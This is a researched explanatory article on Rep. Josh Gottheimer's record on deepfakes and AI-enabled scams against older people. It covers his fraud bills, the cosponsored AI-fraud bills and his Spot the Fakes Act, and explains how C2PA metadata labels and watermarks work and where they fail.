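# Josh Gottheimer on AI Deepfakes and AI-Enabled Scams

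## Who Josh Gottheimer is and how his work came to include deepfakes

Josh Gottheimer is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives who has represented New Jersey's Fifth District, in the north of the state, since January 2017. The Free Press's *Rep. Josh Gottheimer* lists him as a founder and vice chairman of the Problem Solvers Caucus, a group of House Democrats and Republicans that looks for bills both parties can support.

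A fairly small part of Josh Gottheimer's work concerns deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people, and the fraud they make easier. Judging by his office's press releases, he spent years on ordinary financial scams before he said much about AI, and when he did, he talked mostly about national security, jobs and American leadership. Deepfakes are a minor topic in both his work on scams and his work on AI.

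### Deepfakes, cloned voices and intimate images

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. For example, a deepfake video might show a mayor telling voters that the polls have closed.

Voice cloning uses AI and a recording of a person to make speech that sounds like them. A scammer might take a short clip of a college student from social media, clone the voice, and phone the student's grandmother to plead for bail money.

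Nonconsensual intimate images are real or AI-made sexual images of an identifiable person, shared without that person's consent. One example is a fake nude that students make from a classmate's photograph with an app and then send around their school.

These categories overlap, but not completely. A cloned voice that a caller passes off as the real speaker's is an audio deepfake. A private photograph that a former partner posts online is a nonconsensual intimate image but involves no AI. Plenty of fraud against older people also needs no AI, because the caller lies about who they are. A bill against scams is therefore not necessarily about deepfakes, even if it would help some victims of them.

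### His committees and the AI commission

Gottheimer's oldest connection to the subject is his seat on the House Financial Services Committee, which oversees banks and securities firms. Scam victims' money often passes through these businesses on its way to the scammer. A University of California, Santa Barbara server hosts a list of web addresses from his House website. One press release address mentions both his appointment to the committee and his first speech on the House floor, which dates the appointment to early 2017. Other addresses record his seats on three of the committee's subcommittees and, later, on a task force on financial technology.

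He also sits on the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other intelligence agencies. His exact starting date is unclear, but he had the seat by February 2025, when a copy of UCSB's list already included the release on his appointment. By June 12, 2025, he was also ranking member of the subcommittee on the NSA and cyber, according to his office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). As ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, he can question witnesses and negotiate over bills, but the chairman, Republican Darin LaHood, sets the agenda.

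Neither committee has jurisdiction over most deepfake law. The Judiciary Committee handles criminal penalties, House Administration handles federal election law, and Energy and Commerce handles most telephone and online consumer protection. Gottheimer's proposals on campaign ads or labels for AI-made content therefore usually go to a committee he does not sit on.

Gottheimer got his broadest AI post on December 9, 2025, when House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries named him a co-chair of a new commission on AI that would meet throughout 2026. Jeffries also named Ted Lieu of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, joined them as ex officio co-chairs, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission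 on AI* (2025).

Gottheimer's office usually calls this body the "House Commission" on AI, omitting "Democratic," though the commission belongs to one party and, unlike a House committee, cannot send a bill to the floor. *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025) lists its tasks as writing the Democrats' agenda on AI, educating Democratic members, and holding briefings with industry, academics and civil society groups.

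The choice of co-chairs immediately drew criticism. Sludge reported in *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) that Gottheimer owns up to tens of millions of dollars' worth of stock in technology giants that want to stop states from regulating AI. (Members of Congress disclose their holdings in wide ranges.) The following month, the Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) pointed out that he had once worked at Microsoft and complained that he and Foushee had already taken positions from the industry's wishlist. His stockholdings are a reason to watch what he does on AI, but some of his statements in 2026 went against what those companies wanted.

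### Bills, votes, letters and press events

A member of Congress can support an idea in several ways, and they are worth very different amounts as evidence.

A House bill has one sponsor, who introduces it and whose office normally settles the text, recruits supporters and pushes for a hearing. The bill then goes to a committee, where most bills stop. If the House and the Senate have not both passed it by the end of the two-year Congress, it lapses and someone has to introduce it again. Cosponsors formally add their names in support, but need not have helped to write it. For example, UCSB's list includes a statement on Gottheimer's decision to cosponsor Abigail Spanberger's TRUST in Congress Act, a ban on stock trading by members. Cosponsoring is a real public commitment, but a smaller one than writing a bill and trying to get it passed.

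Members vote on a bill only if it reaches the floor, and everyone present can vote. A vote is good evidence of a member's position but weak evidence of who did the work, especially when nearly everyone votes yes or the provision is a few lines in a very large package.

Letters to companies and agencies generally have no legal force, but they can still work, since a company may prefer fixing a problem to arguing with a congressman. Gottheimer's office publicly called on Apple to repair flaws in its parental controls, and later announced that Apple had released a software update "following" his call. He may well deserve the credit, but the order of events does not prove it. The same caution applies to any letter about AI.

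A press event takes the least effort. At one event, a member of Congress can announce a bill he has introduced, a bill he plans to introduce, someone else's bill, and a request to an agency as a single plan or strategy, so each item needs to be checked separately.

The office's wording makes it harder to check Gottheimer's role in a bill. Its headlines describe bills as "Gottheimer-led," "Gottheimer-backed" or "Gottheimer-sponsored," and say he is "helping" to introduce or pass others. In December 2025 the office said he had "helped lead" four AI bills, which could describe either a sponsor or an early cosponsor. House procedure has no formal rank of "co-lead." The official congressional entry for each bill names its sponsor, so it is the safer guide.

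Republicans have held the House majority since January 2023, and the majority decides which bills get a committee vote and which reach the floor. Gottheimer is a Democrat, so a bill of his that stalled in those years doesn't by itself show that he failed to push it.

### From consumer fraud to AI rules, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024, Gottheimer's work closest to deepfakes was on consumer fraud, especially his Senior Security Strategy, a set of proposals against scams on older people. AI was a separate and much smaller part of his work, and his best-documented appearance on it from this period was unrelated to fraud.

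That appearance was at TechNet Day, the annual Washington event of TechNet, an association of technology companies. WRNJ Radio published his office's release, *Gottheimer, Problem Solvers Caucus members speak on importance of AI*, without a date. He appeared with Democrat Susie Lee of Nevada and Republican Brandon Williams of New York. Williams served only from January 2023 to January 2025, so the event took place in 2023 or 2024, most likely in April 2024. The theme of the 24th annual TechNet Day was American leadership in AI, and The Hill's *Advancing America's Leadership in AI* announced an event with TechNet for Wednesday, April 10, which matches the 2024 calendar. Neither detail confirms that he spoke that day.

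His quoted remarks were general. He said that cooperation between parties and between sectors was the key to making the United States "the world's AI leader," building a workforce for AI, and "ensuring AI works for all." The other topics his office listed were workforce development, the CHIPS Act (the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor factories), immigration and digital trade. The list did not include deepfakes or scams, but the source is a press release rather than a transcript, so he may have said more.

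The TechNet release is also the only one on UCSB's list with AI in its headline. The list, as copied in February 2025, runs to many hundreds of pages and covers his whole career up to then. No headline on it contains "deepfake" or "voice cloning." More than a dozen headlines mention scams against older people, and headlines also mention robocalls, identity theft and the theft of food benefits.

The list of releases is decent evidence of what Gottheimer's office chose to advertise, but much weaker evidence of what he said, because a release about robocalls or social media scams could easily discuss cloned voices without mentioning them in the headline. The list also gives only web addresses, without dates, and the long ones are cut off. It supports only the conclusion that his office did not present deepfakes as a separate subject before 2025.

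In 2025 AI became a regular part of Gottheimer's work, mainly through security. He also ran for governor of New Jersey that year, and his campaign used an AI-generated ad. When he became co-chair of the AI commission in December, his office mentioned deepfakes in one clause of its release, listing "deep fakes are shut down" as a goal between keeping children safe and creating new jobs. His office did not say in the release how to shut them down. Most of it concerns economic growth, competition with China and the protection of sensitive data.

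The AI bills that the office listed on that occasion also cover subjects other than deepfakes. The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act would let financial regulators set up labs to test AI projects. The Liquid Cooling for AI Act concerns more efficient data centers. The Growing University AI Research for Defense Act would create an AI institute at a senior military college; its short name, the GUARD Act, could be confused with that of a separate bill on scams. The last bill on the list, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the NSA write a playbook for protecting AI systems from theft. According to his office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would set federal standards for finding and controlling AI agents, which are programs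 that carry out tasks on their own. Gottheimer's record does include a bill on deepfakes, the Spot the Fakes Act, which deals with labels for AI-made content.

During 2026 he commented on nearly every kind of AI rule. On March 20, in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026), he gave a White House framework for AI policy some credit on child safety and energy costs, but objected that it "broadly blocks state AI laws" and lacked key consumer protections. Lawyers use the term preemption when a federal law or policy displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption directly affects deepfakes because much of the existing American law on them is state law. His objection is also awkward for his critics, because the companies in Sludge's report were asking for preemption.

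In June, Gottheimer called the White House's AI executive order a step in the right direction but criticized its weak enforcement, saying in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth." Two days later he, Lieu and Foushee declined to support a draft AI bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, writing in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment." Gottheimer still worked with Obernolte, and by September the two were leading the AI LABS Act, which would help schools build AI labs and train teachers, according to his office's *Gottheimer Unveils Bipartisan Back-to-School Agenda for AI in K-12 Education* (2026).

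Capitol Releases, an outside archive of congressional press releases, lists 25 entries under *Josh Gottheimer* between April 29 and June 16, 2026. Four have AI in the headline: the executive order, the Obernolte-Trahan draft, a fact-finding trip by the commission's co-chairs to the San Francisco Bay Area, and a bill to ban AI "surveillance pricing" in grocery stores and delivery services. In a fifth, he praises the AI company Anthropic for acting on his concerns. So AI went from one headline in about eight years to five in seven weeks. None of the 25 headlines mentions deepfakes, though the period is short and the releases themselves may discuss them.

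## Scams against older people and the use of cloned voices

Since May 2022, Gottheimer's office has used the name Senior Security Strategy for most of his work on fraud, a changing collection of bills, letters and events. According to Advertiser News North's *Gottheimer announces new senior security strategy to combat robocalls* (2022), the first version consisted of two bills and a letter. One bill would give states money to fight financial fraud, and the other would set up a task force at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments. The letter asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) which phone companies had not installed the anti-robocall technology that federal law required. Both bills passed the House but stalled in the Senate, so they were reintroduced in later years.

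### Midland Park, February 2023

On February 3, 2023, Gottheimer announced new steps in the strategy at a senior center in Midland Park, New Jersey. His office published a summary and the full speech in *Gottheimer Announces New Steps for Senior Security Strategy to Combat Financial Scams* (2023). Besides the task force and the state grants, he promoted the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act, which the House had passed that week by 419 to 0. The bill would let mutual funds delay a sale if they suspect someone is exploiting the investor. His office called it "Gottheimer-led," though Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, called it "my" bill in a later debate (Congressional Record, 2025). CFP Board (2026), which certifies financial planners, credited both of them when the House passed it again in June 2026, by 414 to 2. The bill still needs to pass the Senate.

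Much of Gottheimer's speech was about familiar scams, such as one in which a fake tax agent threatened his mother. But he also described a cloned-voice scam quite accurately. "The technology exists today to sound just like your grandson or granddaughter," he said, adding that the caller would know family details from the internet. He never used the words "artificial intelligence," and nothing he announced that day addressed voice cloning.

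Gottheimer said scams cost older Americans more than $36 billion a year, citing the National Council on Aging. Nine months earlier, his office had put the figure at nearly $3 billion. The two figures must count different things, because fraud did not grow twelvefold in nine months. Most likely, the smaller one covers reported losses and the larger one is an estimate that includes unreported losses.

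### Caller ID spoofing and voice cloning

At Midland Park, Gottheimer also said he "helped pass" the TRACED Act of 2019, which requires phone companies to verify that the number on the caller ID matches the caller's real number, and to offer robocall blocking at no extra charge. The law also helps the FCC trace illegal robocalls back to the phone companies responsible for them.

The law deals with caller ID spoofing, which disguises the number a call comes from. Scammers can also use a cloned voice on the same call, and Public News Service (2023) reported that a trusted number combined with a relative's voice is very convincing. The phone company checks only the number, so a cloned-voice call from a scammer's own number passes the check.

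Gottheimer's office wrote that the SEC task force would report on "robocalls and voice spoofing," but it did not say whether "voice spoofing" meant disguising a phone number or imitating a voice.

### Fair Lawn, May 2024

Gottheimer held his next big event on scams at the senior center in Fair Lawn on May 6, 2024, and its main subject was social media. According to WRNJ Radio's *Gottheimer announces new action to combat senior scams on social media*, he sent a letter to the chief executives of Meta and X (formerly Twitter) asking for warning labels on content and accounts flagged as likely scams, limits on those accounts' reach, and a prominent way for users to report fraud, with the FBI's contact details.

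In the letter, Gottheimer asked the companies to find scam accounts through "crowdsourcing and artificial intelligence." Neither he nor his office mentioned AI as a tool for scammers in the announcement. The labels he requested would mark suspected fraud whether or not the scammer used AI, unlike metadata labels, which record that a file came from AI.

He also announced the introduction of the state grants bill, the Empowering States to Protect Seniors from Bad Actors Act, with Republican Zach Nunn of Iowa and Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. He had promised in Midland Park 15 months earlier to introduce it "in the coming days." States could use the SEC's grants to hire investigators, teach older people about scams and buy new technology, which might include deepfake detection software but would not have to. The 2024 bill lapsed in January 2025.

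Gottheimer cited FBI figures for 2023, when more than 100,000 older people reported scams. Their losses totaled more than $3.4 billion, an average of $33,915 each.

### The GUARD Act and the Senior Security Act, 2025

In April 2025 Gottheimer's office announced the Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception (GUARD) Act under the headline *Gottheimer Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Seniors From Scams* (2025), although Nunn is the sponsor and Gottheimer is one of the cosponsors. The bill would let state and local police spend certain federal grants on fraud investigations. Federal agencies could also help them trace payments on blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers. The bill mainly targets "pig butchering," in which a scammer builds a victim's trust and then steals their money through a fake investment.

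His office cited a median loss of $9,000 for people over 70 in 2021, compared with $2,400 for all ages, but did not mention AI. The "cutting-edge technologies" in his statement are tools for the police, but the official title in U.S. Congress' *Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception Act* includes "general financial fraud," so police could also use the bill's money on a cloned-voice case. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 52 to 0 on May 13, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *GUARD Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already approved a companion bill, according to Nunn's office in *Nunn Bills to Protect Retirees from Fraud, Combat AI Threats* (2026).

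Gottheimer's Senior Security Act passed the House by voice vote on July 21, 2025. It would create the SEC task force, which would look for problems facing investors over 65, recommend changes to rules and laws, and report to Congress every two years. The task force could not fine anyone or stop a payment. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to need five employees. It could not publish its first report until the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had completed a study of elder fraud. The office would have up to two years to do so, and Congress might wait longer than that for the task force's first findings.

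The bill's full text, reproduced in the Congressional Record, does not mention AI, robocalls or voices. It requires a summary of "recent trends and innovations," which could well cover cloned voices if the staff chose to include them. In the House debate, Gottheimer said the reports would include "all the developments in artificial intelligence that are impacting seniors," and warned that AI would make scams more common. This is his only statement for the strategy's main events and bills that names AI as a threat. His office left that statement out of its announcement the next day, *House Unanimously Passes Gottheimer's Bipartisan Bill* (2025).

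PolicySoup's *Senior Security Act of 2025* lists the bill as waiting in the Senate Banking Committee. According to Wagner, the House had also passed it in each of the three previous Congresses. The bill has until the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, to pass.

### How much of the money AI accounts for

In the July 2025 debate, Gottheimer repeated the $36 billion estimate and added that the average victim loses $34,000. That average matches the FBI's figure for cases reported in 2023, when reported losses totaled $3.4 billion. He had combined an estimate of all losses with an average from a much smaller set of reports.

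People over 60 reported losing more than $7.7 billion in 2025, over twice the 2023 figure, according to the newest FBI data, cited in *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony for the Consumer Federation of America. Americans of all ages reported losing $20.87 billion. The federation estimates that the true loss for people over 60 was above $54 billion, because most victims never report.

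AI accounts for a small part of the reported losses. The Senate Aging Committee (2026) put AI-related losses at $893 million for all ages, about 4 percent of the total. Older people lost over $350 million to AI-related scams, a little under 5 percent of their losses, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Cracks Down On AI Scams Against Seniors* (2026). The headline of WSHU's *Seniors lost $8 billion to AI scams last year* (2026) therefore overstates the AI losses by a factor of about 20, because the $8 billion covers every kind of scam. The official share is probably too low, though, because a victim who thinks they heard their grandson may never learn that AI made the voice.

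### Four bills by other members

Gottheimer has cosponsored three of the four main bills that other members of Congress have written specifically about AI and fraud. He joined all three between July 16 and August 8, 2025, months after their sponsors introduced them and around the time of his speech on the Senior Security Act.

The QUIET Act, from Democrat Eric Sorensen of Illinois, would require robocalls and texts to disclose at the start if they use AI to imitate a human. It would also double the maximum fines for using AI to impersonate a person or company in order to defraud. The Congressional Record (2025) lists Gottheimer as a new cosponsor on August 8. PolicyRisk's *QUIET Act* shows 19 cosponsors before him and no committee vote.

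The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, introduced by Democrat Brittany Pettersen of Colorado, would give the Treasury secretary and six financial regulators a year to report on how banks can protect customers from AI fraud. The bill contains no new penalties and would not require banks to adopt specific technology, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 1734*. Gottheimer became a cosponsor on July 16 (Congressional Record, 2025). The bill is still in the Financial Services Committee, where he sits.

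Another of Nunn's bills, the AI PLAN Act, would have the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments write a national strategy against AI-enabled fraud, misinformation and cyber threats. When Nunn introduced an earlier version, his office's *New Bill Alert* (2024) cited an Arizona mother who received a fake kidnapping call in her daughter's cloned voice. Gottheimer cosponsored the current version on August 8, 2025. It has gone further than the other three bills, reaching the full House on June 24, 2026, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities Act* (2026).

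Gottheimer is not listed as a cosponsor of the AI Fraud Accountability Act, the only one of the four bills that would create a new crime. Republican Vern Buchanan of Florida introduced it in 2026 with Democrat Darren Soto. It would outlaw using a highly realistic digital impersonation of a real or imaginary person to defraud someone. The maximum sentence would be three years in prison, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 7786*, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also bring civil cases. PolicyRisk, a private tracker, lists only Soto and Jeff Van Drew, a New Jersey Republican, as cosponsors, but its last entry is from April 13, 2026, so Gottheimer could have joined later.

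### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a scammer finds a video of a college student on social media and clones his voice. (A participant in a U.S. Senate hearing said that 17 words of real speech are enough.) The scammer then phones the student's grandmother in Bergen County. She hears what sounds like her grandson crying and saying that he caused a car accident and needs $9,000 for bail.

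Before the call, the state grants bill would probably help her most, because it could pay for a class at her senior center where she might learn to hang up and call her grandson back. The letter to Meta and X would do little, because the scammer only has to copy a public video and never contacts her through the platform. The three bills that call for reports or a strategy might eventually produce good advice, but it would help her only if she heard about it.

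When a scammer calls a grandmother using her grandson's cloned voice, the TRACED Act helps if the scammer also fakes the grandson's number, because her phone company may spot the mismatch. It does not help if the scammer uses a real number and says the grandson is borrowing a phone. The QUIET Act might require the call to begin with a notice that the voice is AI, but someone committing fraud will not give one. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the House version also exempts calls that need substantial human intervention, so a scammer who dials by hand might not be covered. Deseret News describes the Senate version as covering any call with an artificial voice.

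The best chance to stop the scam comes when the victim goes to get the money, but few of the measures apply then. If she sells mutual fund shares, the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act would let the fund delay the payment. The Act would not cover cash withdrawals from her checking account or gift card purchases. A man at the Fair Lawn event said that he had gone to a CVS to buy two $500 gift cards for a scammer and that the staff had warned him (Eustice, 2024, *Seniors learn about potential scams as Rep. Gottheimer introduces legislation*). The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act could lead banks to train tellers to give similar warnings, if the banks followed the regulators' advice.

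After a cloned-voice scam call, the GUARD Act would let the victim's local police use federal grant money on the case. Federal agencies could help trace her payment if she used cryptocurrency, but their tracing tools would not work on cash handed to a courier. If the scammer were found and arrested, prosecutors could bring charges under the AI Fraud Accountability Act. The Senior Security Act would do almost nothing for her because its task force studies problems facing investors, and she was not investing.

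### General fraud law and AI-specific law

Gottheimer's bills are nearly all general anti-fraud measures, and there is a good case for that. They apply whether the caller's voice is cloned or human, and they cover the roughly 95 percent of older people's reported losses that the FBI does not link to AI. Police and prosecutors do not have to prove how the scammer made the voice, which could be very difficult if nobody recorded the call. Federal wire fraud law already covers the invented case and carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with three years in Buchanan's bill.

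Supporters of AI-specific law reply that cheap voice cloning has changed the crime. In *The AI Fraud Accountability Act Makes Clear That If You Use AI*, published by Rep. Vern Buchanan's office, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argued that current fraud laws do not suit a time when people can clone a voice on a laptop in minutes. Because adding new crimes would not fix that alone, the better argument for Buchanan's bill is that it gives the FTC clear authority over these impersonations and promotes cooperation with other countries, where many scammers work.

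AI-specific bills can also address problems that general ones miss. Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice, so a scammer with a cloned voice could try to fool the bank without calling the customer. Pettersen's bill explicitly mentions this risk, while the Senior Security Strategy does not. But none of the four bills, as their sponsors and the trackers describe them, would require companies that sell voice-cloning tools to check that people have agreed to have their voices copied.

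## Labels that show content was made with AI

Gottheimer's own bill on deepfakes, the Spot the Fakes Act, would require AI-generated content to carry a label inside the file. He announced it on July 1, 2026, with Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, and Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. As they described it, the bill would not ban any deepfake. Someone could still make a fake video of a mayor saying the polls have closed, but a social media platform could check the file and warn viewers that AI made it.

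### The Spot the Fakes Act

The FTC would work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write the technical rules for how the label appears in a file's metadata. It would then enforce those rules as it does other consumer protection law, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Legislation to Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026).

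Gottheimer introduced the bill on July 2 as H.R. 9578. The Congressional Record lists Kean and Liccardo as cosponsors. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Kean has a seat. It appears to have had no hearing or vote since.

Gottheimer's office advertised "Built-In Metadata Labels," but the bill's official title also covers labels applied "by other technological means," which could include a watermark.

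The office did not say in its announcement who would have to add the label. It would most likely be the company that runs the AI generator, because earlier labeling bills put the duty on those companies and the FTC could police a few dozen of them much more easily than everyone who makes a picture with AI.

The office also did not define "AI-generated," which is hard to do. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" labels on real photographs that photographers had only retouched with AI tools, and after complaints it changed the wording to "AI info." Gottheimer said Americans deserve to know whether a machine made what they are "seeing, reading, or hearing," so he apparently wants labels on text too. But metadata works poorly for text because it is lost when someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into an email.

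The office also did not say whether the bill would forbid removing a label. That may be the most important detail, because platforms often discard metadata when they process uploads.

Jewish Federations of North America endorsed the bill as a defense against AI-made antisemitic content, according to the Jewish Federation of Cape Cod's *Federations support Spot the Fakes Act in fight against online antisemitism*. A label would show that AI made a hateful image, but the platform would still decide whether to take it down.

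### Metadata labels, visible labels and watermarks

A metadata label is information inside the file that software can read but people do not see or hear in the content. A visible label is something people notice without any tool, such as a caption under a video or the disclaimer on Gottheimer's AI-generated campaign ad. A watermark, in the strict sense, is a pattern that the generator works into the content, for example by slightly changing the colors of an image's pixels. People cannot see the pattern, but a matching detector can find it.

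Many people use "watermark" more loosely. *California's Other Big AI Bill*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, pointed out that the word can mean metadata attached to an image or a subtle pattern in the wording of AI-written text. The distinction matters because anyone can delete metadata without changing the picture, while removing a watermark usually means altering it.

People can see a visible label at a glance, but they can also crop it out. Metadata can hold a lot of detail. A watermark holds less, and a platform needs the right detector to read it, but it is much more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot. The Mozilla Foundation's *In Transparency We Trust* rated machine-readable methods only "fair" at reducing the harm from undisclosed AI content, and concluded that neither these methods nor labels aimed at people were enough alone.

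### How a C2PA record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a voluntary technical standard, also called C2PA, for recording where a file came from and how it was changed. Gottheimer's office said his bill builds on the standard and listed Adobe, Microsoft, Google, the BBC and Intel among its backers. The FTC could still choose a different format.

When an AI generator that follows the standard makes an image, it writes a record called a manifest into the file. The manifest contains statements about the image, such as that a particular company's AI model created it. It also contains a hash of the image, a short string of characters that software calculates from the image data. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.

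The company's software then signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the company should have. It also attaches a certificate in which an outside authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to the company. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but making a new signature requires the private key.

A platform that receives the file first checks the signature with the public key. It then confirms that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts, recalculates the image's hash and compares it with the one in the record. If all three checks pass, the platform can tell users that AI made the image. If someone altered the image in ordinary software and left the old record in place, the hashes will differ and the check will fail. Editing software that supports C2PA can add a new signed record that keeps the older one in the file's history.

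A valid signature proves that someone with the company's key signed the record and that nobody has changed the record or the image since. It does not prove that the statements in the record are true or that the picture shows a real event. For example, someone could use a C2PA camera to photograph a deepfake on a monitor. The new file would have a valid signature and a correct statement that a camera took the picture. A missing record does not prove that an image is fake, because many real photographs have no record.

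### One image, from generator to screenshot

Suppose a man asks an AI generator for a picture of a New Jersey highway under six feet of water. The generator labels the file with a signed C2PA record, and he downloads it. The label is still intact, and would probably stay intact if he emailed the file to a friend as an attachment.

He posts the picture on social media instead. Platforms usually shrink and compress pictures, which creates a new file, and many drop the old metadata when they do this. Dropping it can protect users' privacy, since metadata can reveal where someone took a photo. To preserve the label, the platform has to read the record before creating the new file. It can then show a label beside the post and write a new record into the new file.

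Next, a neighbor takes a screenshot. Her phone saves the pixels on her screen as a new file, without the C2PA record. The platform's visible label remains only if it was in the shot and she does not crop it out. When she posts the screenshot on another platform, nothing in the metadata suggests AI. That platform could still detect the fake if the generator had added a watermark and the platform had the detector for it.

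C2PA lets the generator store a copy of the record in an online database and add a watermark that points to it, so that a platform can recover the record after the file has lost it. This works only if someone maintains the database and the platform checks for the watermark.

Journalists have tested how often platforms show these labels. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches C2PA records, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the video's description to see this. The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that it had placed 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which labeled only about 30 percent of them.

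One video is a very small sample. In Indicator's larger test, some failures may have occurred because the generators attached no label for the platforms to read. Both tests came before new labeling laws took effect in August 2026, so platforms may do better now. Still, the results suggest that a law requiring only generators to add labels would leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Earlier and competing bills

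In November 2023, Kean introduced an earlier labeling bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, after students at Westfield High School in New Jersey allegedly made fake sexual images of classmates. According to the Office of Rep. Tom Kean Jr.'s *Kean Introduces Bill to Provide More Transparency on AI-Generated Content* (2023), the bill would have required AI developers to include a "prominently displayed disclosure." It would also have required developers and the companies licensing their systems to take steps against the systematic publication of unlabeled content. Social media platforms would have joined a working group on best practices, but Kean's office mentioned no labeling duty for them.

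Gottheimer does not appear to have cosponsored Kean's bill. As of August 2024, LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* listed only two cosponsors, Republican Carlos Gimenez of Florida and Democrat Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey.

In March 2024, Democrat Anna Eshoo of California introduced a more demanding bill with Republican Neal Dunn of Florida. The *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) would have required companies offering generative AI applications to put a machine-readable disclosure in images, video and audio, and to take reasonable measures to stop people from removing it. Companies would also have had to let users add details such as the model's name and which part of the content AI had made. The FTC would have had two years to write the rules, and companies could have complied by following FTC-approved industry guidelines.

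Eshoo's bill would also have required platforms to show users the disclosure clearly on uploaded content and prohibited platforms from removing it. In the flooded highway example, the man's followers would have seen a label, though it could still have been missing from the neighbor's screenshot. Adobe, one of C2PA's founders, praised the bill for recognizing the separate roles of AI models and platforms, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan House bill seeks labeling and disclosures for AI deepfakes*.

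*Us Congress House Bill HB7766*, from the private tracker LegiPlex, lists Gottheimer as a cosponsor of Eshoo's bill but gives no date for his support. He was not one of the three original cosponsors, so he must have joined later.

Both bills lapsed in January 2025. Valerie Foushee, Gottheimer's fellow co-chair on the AI commission, brought back a version of Eshoo's bill in April 2026 with Democrat Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican James Moylan of Guam, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Beyer, and Moylan Introduce the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI* (2026). A narrower bill with the same name would direct NIST to support research, testing and standards, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act*.

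In the Senate, Democrats Mark Warner and Brian Schatz and Republican John Curtis announced another labeling bill on June 25, 2026, six days before Gottheimer announced his. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act* (2026) would require visible and machine-readable labels and stop platforms from removing them. In the announcement, Warner called the bill a "disclosure and anti-circumvention model" (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

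Gottheimer's bill seems modest compared with these. His office said it would help platforms identify AI content "and take appropriate action," but did not announce any requirement that they do so. That may make the bill easier to pass, since many large technology companies already support C2PA, but it would also let platforms decide whether to fix the upload problem.

Other laws already require some companies to add labels. California requires covered AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, effective August 2, 2026, according to the California State Assembly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes another state law that requires large platforms to disclose provenance data, meaning information about a file's origin and history. Connecticut, Utah and Washington enacted labeling laws in 2026, according to Pluribus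 News' *New laws require labels on AI-generated content*. Binding labeling rules in the European Union also began on August 2, 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*.

The United States still has no federal standard for recording the origin of AI-made media, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. The Spot the Fakes Act could give companies one national format and the FTC clear authority to enforce it. Gottheimer's office did not say whether the Act would override state labeling laws. Overriding them would be somewhat inconsistent with his complaint in March that the White House's framework blocked state AI laws.

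### Whether mandatory labels would help

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes mandatory labels. Its *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) calls them "neither a reasonable nor effective solution" and argues that policymakers should build trust in digital content generally instead of singling out AI.

The most obvious weakness of these labels is that a determined deceiver can remove them with a screenshot or free software. Congress could make removal illegal. The COPIED Act, a 2024 bill, would do so with a limited exception for security research, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary. But a ban would deter only people who thought they might be caught.

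Open models make evasion even easier because anyone can download one, run it on their own computer and delete the code that adds the label. A law could require the model's publisher to include that code, but stopping every user from deleting it would be close to impossible.

Labels could also make unlabeled fakes look more credible. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people rate the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. The warnings came from fact-checkers and weren't about AI, so the evidence is indirect, but the same thing could easily happen if people learned to expect a label on everything AI makes.

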